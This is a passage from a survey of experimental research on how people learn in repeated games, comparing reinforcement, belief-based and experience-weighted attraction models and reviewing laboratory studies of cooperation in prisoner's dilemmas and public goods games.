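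In weighted fictitious play, older moves count for less. Nyarko and Schotter (2000), in *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, use Cheung and Friedman's version, in which the last move has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. Suppose Bob shows tails three times and then heads. With γ = 1, which is ordinary fictitious play, Ann thinks he will show tails next with probability 0.75. With γ = 0.5, she thinks the probability is 0.47, and with γ = 0, she expects him to repeat his last move, heads.

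The noisy version applies the logit formula to the expected payoffs. With β = 1 and expected payoffs of 2.4 and 1.6, Ann shows tails with probability 0.69 instead of 1.

In the 4-3-1-0 dilemma, defection always pays 1 more than cooperation, so at β = 1 a player of this kind cooperates in 27 percent of rounds from start to finish. The player's beliefs about the partner may change a great deal, but they don't affect the player's choices. Most comparisons of the two kinds of learning used games like matching pennies instead, where beliefs do affect choices and nobody has a reason to cooperate.

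### Where the two kinds of learning part

Suppose Ann shows heads and Bob shows tails. Ann earns 0, and she can see that tails would have paid 4. Under the basic Roth–Erev rule, she adds 0 to her propensity for heads and doesn't change her propensity for tails, so she is as likely to show heads as before. Under fictitious play, she now thinks Bob is more likely to show tails, so she becomes more inclined to show tails herself. If she had won with heads, both rules would have made her more inclined to show heads.

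The difference can disappear under other reinforcement rules. If Ann follows the Bush–Mosteller rule with equal steps θ and treats 0 as a failure, her choice probabilities move a fraction θ of the way towards whatever Bob showed, as in the guessing task. After a long history, a weighted belief with γ = 1 − θ moves in the same way, so the probability that Ann shows tails equals the probability that a belief learner in her place would assign to Bob showing tails. A game with two actions and two payoffs is therefore a poor test of reinforcement against belief learning, unless the researcher already knows how people turn beliefs into choices.

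### Experience-weighted attraction

Camerer and Ho built both kinds of learning into one rule, experience-weighted attraction or EWA. A player has an attraction *A* for each action and an experience weight *N*, which measures how much past experience stands behind the attractions. After each round,

*N*(*t*) = ρ*N*(*t* − 1) + 1

*A*ⱼ(*t*) = [φ*N*(*t* − 1)*A*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + *w*ⱼπⱼ(*t*)] / *N*(*t*)

Here πⱼ(*t*) is the payoff that action *j* earned or would have earned, given what the partner did. The weight *w*ⱼ is 1 for the action the player took and δ for every other action. The parameter φ sets how much of the old attractions carries over, and ρ does the same for old experience. The logit formula usually converts attractions into choice probabilities.

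In the earlier example of Ann's loss, both her attractions start at 2, her experience weight is 1, φ is 1, and she gives half weight to foregone payoffs. The numerator is 2 + 0 = 2 for heads and 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 for tails. If ρ = 0, the experience weight stays at 1 and these are her new attractions. If ρ = 1, the experience weight rises to 2, which halves them to 1 and 2.

| Rule | δ | ρ | Attraction of heads | Attraction of tails | Probability of tails next (β = 1) |
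|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement with running totals | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Half weight, totals | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Half weight, averages | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Fictitious play | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.88 |

The last row matches fictitious play because attractions of 2 and 2 correspond to a belief, backed by one round of experience, that Bob is equally likely to show either side. After he shows tails, the belief becomes three to one in favour of tails, which makes heads worth 1 and tails worth 3. In general, δ = 1 with ρ = φ gives weighted fictitious play, and δ = 0 with ρ = 0 gives running totals that fade at the rate φ. Belief learning therefore has the same effect on choices as reinforcing every action by what it would have earned.

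The parameter ρ also affects how strongly players can come to favour one action under logit choice. If an action earns 3 every round and φ is 0.9, its attraction rises towards 30 when ρ = 0 but stays at 3 when ρ = φ.

In the dilemma, a round of mutual cooperation adds 3 to the numerator for cooperation and 4δ to the numerator for defection, so it strengthens cooperation more than defection only if δ is below three-quarters.

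### The first contests

Mookherjee and Sopher's *Learning-Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game* (1994) compares two groups of ten pairs playing matching pennies. Only one group received information about the opponent's past choices and payoffs. In the other group, players' past results affected what they did next. The informed players came much closer to choosing at random each round, independently of the past, as equilibrium requires.

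Mookherjee and Sopher (1997), in *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, then gave everyone full information but more actions. Master's students in Delhi played win-or-lose games with four or six actions for 40 rounds against a fixed opponent. The average student earned 150 rupees, about a quarter of the cost of a month's room and board in a dormitory. Three to five minutes passed between rounds, and each student had a written record of past play.

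Mookherjee and Sopher tested whether players' choices were better predicted by the average payoff they had received from each action or by the payoff they could expect from it, based on beliefs that the opponent would keep to past frequencies. They judged fit by the Akaike criterion, which penalizes models for extra parameters. Received payoffs did better in six of the eight groups, which were the row and column players in each of four versions of the game. They mention only one exception, the row players in the low-stakes game with four actions, but by their own figures expected payoffs also did better for the row players in the low-stakes game with six actions. Even there, the belief model oddly implied that some actions became less popular when their expected payoff rose.

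Each game also contained an action that never paid more than a certain other action and sometimes paid less. A belief learner who doesn't make mistakes would never choose it, while a reinforcement learner has to try it to learn what it pays. Students chose it between 1 and 10 percent of the time, mostly in clusters early on, and then largely stopped. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since they chose it more often when the stakes were doubled. Some students may have needed a few rounds to read the table properly, which would produce much the same pattern.

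Together, the two experiments suggest that people rely on their own payoffs when they lack information about the opponent or have many actions to compare. In the 1997 experiment, simple averages over the whole past also fitted the data better than averages over five rounds, for both received and expected payoffs.

Camerer and Ho used Barry Sopher's data in their 1999 article, along with data from a coordination game and a guessing game. They estimated each model on part of the data and used it to predict the rest. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that reinforcement often fit the estimation data better than belief learning but predicted the remaining data worse. EWA generally beat both, though belief learning did better in some constant-sum games. Because EWA contains both models as special cases, it must fit the estimation data at least as well as either, so only its predictions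 count as evidence for it. The estimates of δ were around 0.5, so people gave a missed payoff roughly half the weight of one they received.

### Asking players what they expect

Belief models were at a disadvantage in these comparisons because researchers had records of players' payoffs but had to infer their beliefs from the opponent's past moves. Nyarko and Schotter asked players for their beliefs directly. Before each of 60 rounds, students at New York University wrote down how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each of two actions. The payment for this prediction fell with the square of its error, so students earned the most on average by reporting what they believed. The game was constant-sum, and in equilibrium both players choose the action called Red 60 percent of the time.

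The table shows the average squared errors for 28 people with fixed opponents. Predicting every choice with probability one half would give an error of 0.25 in the first column of numbers.

| Model | Error in predicting choices | Error in predicting changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logit response to stated beliefs | 0.126 | 0.255 |
| EWA | 0.198 | 0.477 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 0.206 | 0.436 |
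| Fictitious play | 0.228 | 0.512 |
| Reinforcement (basic Roth–Erev) | 0.247 | 0.527 |

Stated beliefs predicted choices better than EWA on both measures for 22 of the 28 people, and better than reinforcement for 20. They predicted one person's choices perfectly and another's no better than a coin toss. The other models' predictions stayed nearly constant, around the middle, while people's choices jumped back and forth.

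The result supports the idea that people act on expectations, but not that they form those expectations by counting their opponent's past moves. Fictitious play did worse than EWA here, and people's stated beliefs changed far more from round to round than any weighted count of past moves. The winning model requires a new report of the player's beliefs just before each choice, so it can't forecast play until someone can predict those beliefs. Some players may also have picked an action on a hunch and then stated a belief to match. Stating beliefs doesn't seem to have altered play, since a control group of 26 people who never stated theirs behaved similarly.

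The comparison was also somewhat biased against reinforcement. Nyarko and Schotter used a proportional choice rule for the reinforcement model and a logit rule for the others, so part of the gap may come from the choice rule rather than from how people learn.

In a 2000 article, Nick Feltovich compared reinforcement and belief learning in games where one player knows something the other doesn't. Both described behaviour better than equilibrium did, and which did better depended on the measure. One measure, resolution, is better for models that predict probabilities close to 0 or 1. A model that always predicts one half can be right on average without helping to predict the next choice.

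### Rules with one parameter

Sarin and Vahid (1999) borrowed the title of Erev and Roth's 1998 study, *Predicting How People Play Games*, and used its twelve games to test a very simple rule. A player updates an estimate of each action's payoff, as in simple Q-learning, but never experiments and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the learning rate is 0.25, a loss pays 0, and Ann's estimates are 3 for heads and 2 for tails. If she shows heads and loses, her estimate for heads falls to 2.25, which is still above 2, so she shows heads again. If she loses again, it falls to 1.69 and she switches to tails.

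Sarin and Vahid simulated each game 200 times and compared average choices over blocks of rounds with those of real players. Their rule explained the data at least as well as the basic Roth–Erev rule, and its relative performance improved in later rounds. They present this as good news for economists who think that people maximize given their beliefs. But the beliefs in their rule are about payoffs, not about what other players will do, so the rule is reinforcement learning without randomness in the choice. Its success is better evidence about how to turn experience into choices than about whether people predict each other.

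Self-tuning EWA also has one parameter, the sharpness of logit choice. The others adjust to experience by fixed formulas. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, set these out for games with two actions and a mixed equilibrium. The player compares the opponent's action frequencies over all rounds, *h*, with those over the last two, *r*:

φ = 1 − ½ Σ(*h* − *r*)²

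Suppose Bob has shown heads in the first eight of ten rounds and tails in the last two. The sum is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28, so φ drops to 0.36, and Ann discards most of what she had learned. If exactly one of the eight heads had come in the last two rounds, φ would have been 0.91. Ann gives a foregone payoff a weight of one half if it is at least as large as the payoff she received, and zero if it is smaller.

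*Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* (2007) reports that the self-tuning rule predicts behaviour in new games as well as the full EWA rule does, and reliably better than quantal response equilibrium, in which players give noisy best responses to each other's noisy choices. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong tested the self-tuning rule on seven games and also measured how much more money participants would have earned by following a theory's advice. This differs from measuring fit, because a model can describe a player's habits closely without suggesting how to beat that player.

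### The same games, two winners

Chmura and colleagues showed how much depends on the yardstick. Their data came from 864 people, who each played one of twelve games for 200 rounds against randomly changing opponents. They used rules with at most one parameter and fitted it to all the games together. Besides self-tuning EWA and a basic reinforcement rule, they tested two new rules:

- **Action-sampling learning** is a belief rule. The player draws a random sample of opponents' past actions, 12 in the best-fitting version, and takes the action that would have done best against it.
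- **Impulse-matching learning** uses foregone payoffs. After each round, the player receives an impulse towards the action that was better against the opponent's move, equal to the difference in payoffs, and chooses in proportion to the accumulated impulses. Losses relative to a safe payoff count double.

The researchers first let simulated players learn from each other for 200 rounds and compared the results with what real people did. These are the figures for one of the games, where row players chose between up and down, and column players between left and right:

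| | Row players choosing up | Column players choosing left |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8% | 69% |
| Impulse-matching | 6% | 57% |
| Action-sampling | 10% | 71% |
| Reinforcement | 12% | 35% |
| Self-tuning EWA | 50% | 50% |

Over all twelve games, impulse-matching fit the data best, followed by action-sampling. Self-tuning EWA and reinforcement fit much worse, and the squared error of self-tuning EWA was 18 times that of impulse-matching. Estimating self-tuning EWA's parameter separately for each game barely improved its fit.

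Chmura and colleagues then used each rule to predict a real person's next choice from that person's history. Self-tuning EWA predicted best, followed by impulse-matching. Only these two rules predicted better than the average frequencies in the experiment, so only they seem to have followed changes in behaviour correctly.

A rule can win at next-round prediction and lose in simulation because next-round prediction uses the player's actual past choices, which keeps errors from building up. If a player shows heads ten times and then tails ten times, the rule "same as last round" correctly predicts 18 of the 19 choices after the first. But if the rule has to generate all twenty choices itself, starting with heads, it never switches to tails. Simulated players also learn from opponents who follow the same rule. Chmura and colleagues suspect that self-tuning players adapt to an inaccurate history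 and so produce more inaccurate history for each other.

Better versions of reinforcement may not do as poorly. The version tested here had no fitted starting propensities. Players chose at random until both actions had earned something, and then in proportion to each action's total payoff, so a few early payoffs could have a large effect. The rule with average payoffs and logit choice did well in the forty random games of 2007.

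### Could the tests have found the answer?

In 2001 Timothy Salmon tested the statistical methods that researchers had been using to identify learning rules from experimental data. He simulated players who followed known rules and applied the methods to their choices. The methods often failed to identify the rule that had produced the choices, and could favour a wrong one.

Part of the reason is that choices are noisy and the rules' predictions are close together. If one rule implies that a player shows heads 55 percent of the time and another implies 60 percent, a researcher would need nearly 800 choices to have an 80 percent chance of telling them apart at the usual level of significance, and each student in Delhi made 40. Long-run play doesn't necessarily distinguish the rules either, since Hopkins found that reinforcement with experimentation and noisy fictitious play often lead to the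 same behavior.

In 2006 Nathaniel Wilcox showed that pooling many people's choices and estimating one set of parameters for everyone can seriously bias the comparison towards reinforcement. Suppose half the players show heads 80 percent of the time, the other half show heads 20 percent of the time, and nobody learns anything. In the pooled data, the probability that a player shows heads is 0.68 after showing heads and 0.32 after showing tails, so players seem to become more likely to repeat a choice once they have made it.

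A reinforcement rule can pick up this pattern because its propensities depend on the player's own past choices. After ten rounds, a player with eight heads is 4,096 times as likely to belong to the first half as to the second, so the propensities indicate which half the player belongs to. Fictitious play uses the opponent's choices, which don't carry this information. Wilcox found the bias toward reinforcement both in comparisons of fit and in rules that combine the two kinds of learning. Camerer and Ho's estimate that foregone payoffs count half as much as received ones may therefore be too low.

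The same doubt applies to the 1997 result from Delhi. Mookherjee and Sopher tested for fixed differences between players and found them insignificant, which is some reassurance, but players may still have differed in how fast they learned or how strongly they responded.

Estimating each person's parameters separately avoids the pooling bias but brings back the shortage of data. Wilcox's compromise is to assume that parameters vary across people according to some distribution and to estimate that distribution. This greatly reduced the bias even when the assumed distribution was wrong.

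Simulating whole games also offers some protection against Wilcox's objection. In Erev and Roth's simulations, the rule did not take a real person's earlier choices as input, so it could not use them as a clue to that person's character. Their results in favour of reinforcement therefore seem safer from the objection than results based on next-round fit. Other kinds of data can help too, such as stated beliefs or, in Kovářík and colleagues' experiment, a record of which information people had looked at.

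### Two signals in the brain

Brain activity provides evidence beyond people's choices. In an imaging study published in 2012, Lusha Zhu, Kyle Mathewson and Ming Hsu had people play a patent race, a game in which two players invest to compete for a prize. The researchers fitted a rule combining reinforcement and belief learning to each person's choices, then used it to calculate two kinds of surprise for every round. The reinforcement error is the gap between the payoff a player received and the one they expected. The belief error reflects how the opponent's move changed what the actions seemed to be worth.

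Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in processing reward, tracked both errors. Activity in the rostral anterior cingulate, a region towards the front of the brain, tracked the belief error in a way that reflected how much a person's choices relied on beliefs. This fits the idea that people use both kinds of learning, in different proportions. The scans are not fully independent evidence, though, because the researchers had to fit a learning rule to people's choices before they could calculate the errors. Any mistake in that step carries over to the analysis of the scans.

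### Opponents who are learning too

Fictitious play assumes that the opponent has fixed habits. If Bob is also learning, Ann's move today affects what he does tomorrow, and she can take that into account. Nyarko and Schotter found that every model they tested predicted choices better under random matching than when players kept the same opponent. They suspected that players who kept the same opponent were trying to outguess each other. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, extend EWA to players who know that others are learning and choose some actions to teach them. Ordinary learning is the special case in which no player is sophisticated in this way.

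Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared rules of this kind with the older ones. In an inspection game, 67 people played an employee for 150 rounds, choosing whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program designed to anticipate how they would react, though they thought it was a person. The researchers used a version of Wilcox's remedy, with each person's parameters drawn from a common distribution.

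The best-fitting rule was influence play, in which the employee also considers how working or shirking will change the employer's next move. It beat reinforcement, fictitious play and choosing at random with fixed probabilities, though its lead over fixed probabilities was only about 2.3 standard errors. Employees simulated with influence play worked 35 percent of the time and switched in 48 percent of rounds, close to the 34 and 46 percent for real employees.

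Another 184 people played rock-paper-scissors for 120 rounds against programs of three levels of sophistication. Their choices best fit a rule in which players keep revising their estimate of how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking. A reward-learning rule, fictitious play and both forms of EWA fit less well. People adapted well to the simplest program but not to the most sophisticated one. This kind of thinking probably helps more against programs that reason in exact steps than against human opponents, so the results are better evidence that people can learn this way than of how often they do.

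Sohail and colleagues ran the same games on language models from 2025, and one case shows that a rule can fit next-round choices well but fail to reproduce play over a whole game. In the inspection game, reinforcement fitted the choices of a DeepSeek model better than any rival rule. But the model had worked in only 1 percent of rounds, while the fitted rule worked in 66 percent when it played the game from the start. When the researchers asked the model to predict the employer's move before each round, fictitious play fitted best instead, partly because the prediction then determined the choice by design.

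## Learning to cooperate in the laboratory, 2001 to 2026

Reinforcement rules fitted to games like matching pennies predict that cooperation will fade when the same two people play a prisoner's dilemma many times, but many pairs learn to cooperate. In one of Rapoport and Chammah's games from the 1960s, players earned 1 each for mutual cooperation and −1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector won 10 and the cooperator lost 10. A player therefore always earned 9 more in the current round by defecting than by cooperating. Yet cooperation rose from about 30 percent in rounds 51 to 100 to more than 50 percent in the last 50 of 300 rounds.

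Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, describe a thesis by H. Danieli in which groups of four people played the game repeatedly. In one condition, each group split into two fixed pairs, and by the last 50 rounds people cooperated 65 percent of the time. In the other, the four changed partners at random after every round, and cooperation ended at 15 percent. They still met the same partner in about one round out of three, but this was evidently too seldom to sustain cooperation. The simple rules therefore predict the right trend when partners keep changing, but not when pairs are fixed.

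### Reinforcing strategies instead of moves

In 2001 Erev and Roth proposed that people reinforce whole strategies as well as single moves. Players in their model could cooperate, defect, or use tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. The rule for learning from payoffs stayed much the same, but the predictions improved considerably.

Suppose a player in the 4-3-1-0 game keeps a strategy for ten rounds and then looks at the total payoff. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating.

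| Player's strategy | Partner always defects | Partner uses tit-for-tat | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 10 | 13 | 40 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In a single round, defection earns one unit more than cooperation, whatever the partner does. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat earns one unit less than always defecting if the partner always defects, and 17 more if the partner uses tit-for-tat. If all partners use one of these two strategies, tit-for-tat earns more on average when more than one partner in 18 uses it. A player who reinforces strategies can therefore learn to cooperate under the same payoffs that lead a player who reinforces moves to defect.

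Reinforcement learning also suits the choice among strategies better than belief learning does. A player who knows the payoff table can work out what another move would have earned in the last round, but working out what another strategy would have earned over ten rounds is much harder, because the partner would have reacted differently. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it uses only the payoffs of strategies the player has actually used.

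### Who chooses the list?

Hanaki, Sethi and colleagues (2002), in *Learning Strategies*, objected that Erev and Roth's choice of tit-for-tat was arbitrary. When a modeller includes the right strategy in advance, that choice accounts for much of the model's result. Hanaki and colleagues gave their simulated players every strategy that needs at most two internal states. Such a strategy specifies a move for each state and which state follows each possible move by the partner. There are 32 ways to write one down, but four of them always choose the first action and another four always choose the second. Counting each of these groups as one strategy leaves 26 different strategies.

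The 1,000 simulated players first practiced for up to 500,000 rounds, occasionally changing partners. All strategies started equally attractive. In each round, a player had a 5 percent chance of reconsidering. When a player reconsidered, the attraction of the strategy just used moved a tenth of the way towards the average payoff it had earned, and the player picked the next strategy by a logit rule. The players then played a 50-round game with a fixed partner, which matched an experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey.

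In McKelvey and Palfrey's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 8 each and mutual defection 2 each, and more than half of the 24 pairs averaged close to 8. Most of the simulated pairs cooperated too. Tit-for-tat survived the practice phase, but another strategy became more common. It cooperates until the partner defects, then defects until the partner defects again. Hanaki and colleagues describe this as punishing until the opponent retaliates, and it is the same strategy as win-stay, lose-shift. It did better than tit-for-tat partly because it exploits partners who always cooperate.

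In Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game, both players want to choose the same action, but each prefers a different one. If they match, the player who prefers that action gets 18 and the other gets 6. If they don't, both get 3. Most human pairs took turns and averaged about 12 each. Players who reinforce single actions, or who use fictitious play, settle on one player's favourite or fail to coordinate, but Hanaki and colleagues' players learned to alternate. One of their two most popular strategies was to insist once on the preferred outcome, then give way until the other player had insisted. The second was to give way once, then insist until the other player had given way. If one player uses the first strategy and their opponent uses the second, they alternate from the first round.

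So people can, in principle, take turns without any concern for fairness, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Hanaki and colleagues tried 324 combinations of parameters and reported mainly the one that did best across four games. Simulated players also had only a 5 percent chance of reconsidering their strategy each round, or two or three revisions in 50 rounds. Most of the simulated cooperation therefore comes from the practice phase, which represents past experience that nobody observed.

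### What players need to see

Some of the earlier aspiration models predict that fixed partners will learn to cooperate even if each sees only their own payoffs. *A Description–Experience Gap in Social Interactions* (Martin, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 120 pairs. Each pair played 200 rounds of the game with payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10, and the experiment varied how much the players could see.

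| What players saw | Cooperation | Mutual cooperation | Cooperation after the partner cooperated | Trend in cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoffs, unaware of a partner | 21% | 6% | 27% | Falling |
| Own payoffs, aware of a partner | 21% | 6% | 22% | Falling |
| Both players' choices and payoffs | 31% | 20% | 47% | Rising |
| The same, plus the payoff table | 43% | 34% | 57% | Rising |

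All four groups started at similar levels of cooperation and then gradually diverged. Knowing that a partner existed made no difference, but people began to cooperate more when they could see what the partner did. For practical reasons, Martin and colleagues did not assign people to conditions at random, but they spread the conditions over the course of the study.

The first two rows are evidence against win-stay, lose-shift as a description of people. Two players who follow it reach mutual cooperation within three rounds, but these pairs cooperated mutually in only 6 percent of rounds. Macy and Flache's gentler rule fits better. In this game, with an aspiration of 0, a round of mutual cooperation closes at most a tenth of the gap to certain cooperation, while being exploited once can undo nearly all the progress made. The same calculation that gave 0.37 for the 4-3-1-0 game gives 0.19 here,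 close to the observed average of 0.21. But by the fitted trend, people's cooperation fell from about 29 percent in the first 25 rounds to about 13 percent in the last 25, which looks more like slowly learning to defect than settling at a stable level. A smaller temptation might have given the uninformed pairs a better chance of learning to cooperate.

### Noisy payoffs

If people learn to cooperate from the payoffs they experience, anything that obscures those payoffs should slow their learning. Psychologists had long known that people and animals learn more slowly when an action is rewarded only some of the time. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) used this finding to make two opposite predictions about the same prisoner's dilemma.

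In the version with fixed payoffs, each player earned 10.5 cents for a round of mutual cooperation. In the noisy version, each had a 10.5 percent chance of winning a dollar. The other payoffs also became chances of winning a dollar, so each outcome was worth the same on average in both versions. Players always saw what their partner had done. A third version paid fixed amounts but also displayed the results of lotteries that didn't affect anyone's earnings. This gave players the same information as in the noisy version, so the experimenters could separate the effect of noisy rewards from the effect of having more to react to.

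In the first experiment, 172 people changed partners after each of 200 rounds. People in this situation normally learn to defect, so slower learning should mean more cooperation. Cooperation fell to about 10 percent within 20 rounds when payoffs were certain, but took 180 rounds to fall that far when they were noisy. The irrelevant lotteries had no effect.

In the second experiment, 198 people played 20 games of ten rounds, with the same partner throughout each game. People normally learn to cooperate early in such games and defect near the end, so slower learning should mean less cooperation in the early rounds.

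| Payoffs | Round 1 of the first game | Round 1 of the last game | Round 10 of the first game | Round 10 of the last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 61% | 93% | 22% | 7% |
| Certain, with irrelevant lotteries | 61% | 92% | 26% | 4% |
| Noisy | 40% | 48% | 40% | 10% |

The small rise in early cooperation with noisy payoffs was not statistically significant. Noise raised cooperation among strangers and lowered it between fixed partners, as expected if noise slows learning. If people had only disliked risky rewards from cooperation, noise should have reduced cooperation in both experiments.

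Noise does more damage between fixed partners because each player's slow learning affects what the other can learn. A player who cooperates throughout a game with a fully cooperative partner still has a one-in-three chance of winning nothing (0.895¹⁰ is about 0.33). If that player then becomes less cooperative, the next partner finds cooperation less rewarding. Strangers learning to defect don't depend on each other's learning, because defection pays more whatever the other person does.

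Players' choices within games support this account. After mutual cooperation in the noisy version, players who won their lottery cooperated again 83 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those who lost. When the lotteries were irrelevant, the figures were 87 and 85 percent. The partner's behaviour still affected players' choices more than luck did.

After mutual cooperation, players who lost while their partner won cooperated again 79 percent of the time, almost as often as when both won (81 percent). Bereby-Meyer and Roth use this to show that unequal luck did not discourage people from cooperating. But the rate for losers in general was only 68 percent, so seeing a partner win seems to have encouraged people much as their own wins did. A reinforcement rule that uses only a player's own payoffs can't explain that effect. But wins were rare, so the comparison probably rests on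 few rounds.

Fewer people cooperated in the very first round of the noisy version, before they could have learned anything. The noise-free version's head start doesn't explain all of the difference, because cooperation also grew in the noise-free sessions that started at only 50 percent. Cooperation was 93 percent in the first round and 7 percent in the last, so people had learned something more complicated than a general inclination to cooperate.

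### Groups of four

In larger groups, people often cooperate more after others have cooperated, a pattern called conditional cooperation. Some experiments found a variant called moody conditional cooperation, in which people did this only if they had cooperated themselves in the previous round. If they had defected, more cooperation by others had no effect on them or made them less cooperative.

In 2016 Ezaki and colleagues showed in simulations that reinforcement learning can produce both patterns, although the learners have no rule for responding to other people. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues then tested the idea on 200 Japanese students in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (2017). In groups of four, the students played 20 rounds each of a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, making 4,000 decisions per game. Half kept the same three partners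 throughout each game, and the other half got new partners every round. Everyone saw what their current group members had chosen and earned in the previous round.

Each round of the dilemma began with 25 yen. A cooperator gave up 15 yen, and each of the other three members received 10. The payoffs in yen were therefore:

| Number of others who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
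| **Defect** | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 |

With these payoffs, reinforcement can look like moodiness. Suppose a player aspires to 32 yen. After cooperating, the player is satisfied only if all three others cooperated too, so more cooperation by others makes the player likelier to cooperate again. After defecting, the player is satisfied if even one other person cooperated, so more cooperation by others makes the player likelier to defect again. The player seems to reciprocate after cooperating and to exploit people after defecting, but is responding only to whether the payoff reached 32 yen.

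In the public goods game, players could put any part of their 25 yen into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each yen contributed gave every player, including the contributor, 0.4 yen.

Cooperation declined over the 20 rounds in both the dilemma and the public goods game, and it was higher among fixed partners. In the dilemma, fixed partners cooperated more after others had cooperated, whatever they had done themselves. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again, at every level of cooperation by others. With changing partners, people's choices in the dilemma hardly depended on what others had done. In the public goods game, people contributed more when others had contributed more, whether partners were fixed or changing.

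Horita and colleagues fitted four models to the choices. In the first, players respond to the others' last choices. In the second, the moody model, they also respond to their own last choice. The third is a Bush–Mosteller rule with a fixed aspiration, and the fourth is a version of the Roth–Erev rule with logit choice. The table gives the Akaike criterion for each model. Lower values are better, and values can be compared only within a column.

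| Model | Dilemma, fixed partners | Dilemma, changing partners | Public goods, fixed partners | Public goods, changing partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 2,423 | 2,279 | 1,316 | 757 |
| Moody conditional cooperation | 2,037 | 1,869 | 715 | −160 |
| Bush–Mosteller | 1,901 | 1,522 | 820 | −218 |
| Roth–Erev | 1,899 | 1,611 | 745 | −222 |

A reinforcement rule fitted best everywhere except in the public goods game with fixed partners. The moody model and the two reinforcement rules differed little in practice. For fixed partners in the dilemma, for instance, their mean squared errors were 0.18 and 0.16.

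### Content with anything

The estimated aspiration level in the dilemma was below 10 yen, the lowest payoff, and the aspirations in the public goods game were also below that game's lowest payoff. Every outcome therefore counted as a success under the fitted rule. A student who cooperated alone and kept only 10 yen became more inclined to cooperate, though less so than one who earned 40.

The estimate is evidence against the aspiration models in which mutual defection disappoints players and pushes them back towards cooperation. According to the estimate, mutual defection made these students more likely to defect again, as it would for Cross's learners, and cooperation did decline.

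The fitted aspiration also changes the explanation of moodiness. If every outcome is a success, earning 55 yen from defecting reinforces defection more strongly than earning 25. By itself, this should make defectors less cooperative when others have cooperated more, but the students became more cooperative. Horita and colleagues report that simulations of the fitted rules nevertheless reproduce the students' pattern, presumably because earlier payoffs still influence players' choices. Someone in a cooperative group has probably earned well from cooperating before, and remains fairly cooperative after an occasional defection.

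However, the low estimate may not measure what people found satisfying. Horita and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone, so their comparison may suffer from the bias towards reinforcement that Wilcox described. If some students nearly always cooperate and others nearly always defect, an aspiration among the payoffs would make the rule predict changes in behaviour that don't occur, while an aspiration below all the payoffs would not. The two models of conditional cooperation use only the previous round, so they can't capture a lasting habit as easily. A model in which each person has their own habit would have been a useful comparison.

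### Why contributions decline

In public goods games, average contributions usually start well above zero and then fall. Two quite different processes could produce this decline:

- **Disappointed reciprocity.** People want to match others but give a little less than they do. If everyone contributes 80 percent of what the others gave last time, contributions of 20 yen shrink to about 7 after five rounds.
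- **Payoff learning.** People start out unsure what pays and gradually discover that contributing costs them money. In Horita and colleagues' game, giving 10 yen more lowers a player's payoff by 6. But if the others together give 15 yen more in the same round, they add 6 yen to the player's payoff and hide the loss, so learning takes time.

Experimenters can separate learning from one's own payoffs from disappointment at other people's stinginess by hiding the other players, so that participants see only their own payoffs. In 2013 Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West compared standard public goods games with a "black box" version, in which participants did not know that their contributions helped anyone. Participants contributed at similar levels in both versions. When the experimenters made the benefits to others more visible, contributions fell.

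Nax, Burton-Chellew, West and Young found two patterns in how people learn in the black box. People were less likely to change their contribution after their payoff had risen than after it had fallen. They also tended to give more still if giving more had coincided with a higher payoff, and to give less if it had coincided with a lower one. Both patterns also appeared among people who had full information, and contributions approached the equilibrium at about the same rate in both conditions.

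This is good evidence that people can learn to stop contributing from their own payoffs alone. It is weaker evidence that fully informed people stop for the same reason, since two different processes can produce the same decline in contributions. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West tried to identify the process in 2015 by comparing rules statistically, and found that learning to raise one's own income explained behaviour best. Horita and colleagues fitted a similar rule to their own public goods data, in which players keep adjusting their contributions in whichever direction has raised their payoffs. It did worse than all four of their main models, including the one with plain conditional cooperation. They attribute the disagreement mostly to the different statistical methods.

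More evidence for reciprocity comes from asking people in advance how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which 61 percent of people gave more as others gave more, 19 percent gave nothing, and 10 percent gave more only up to a point. But in 2016 Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and West found the same types among people who knew they were playing with computers. These people had no one to be fair to, so at least some apparent reciprocity must come from misunderstanding the game. According to Hausladen and colleagues, the more common view is that contributions reflect both confusion and concern for others, and researchers still dispute the proportions.

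Seeing what the partner did helped pairs cooperate in Martin and colleagues' experiment, but seeing how others gained reduced contributions to a public good. A player who reciprocates in a pair affects only one person, who can respond, while a player who withholds a contribution from a group also punishes the people who contributed.

### Changes of mind

Both explanations of declining contributions describe fairly smooth changes, but many people's contributions don't change smoothly. Earlier attempts to sort participants into types left about 18 to 32 percent in groups with names such as "confused" or "others". Hausladen and colleagues examined 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants to see whether the people in these groups had anything in common.

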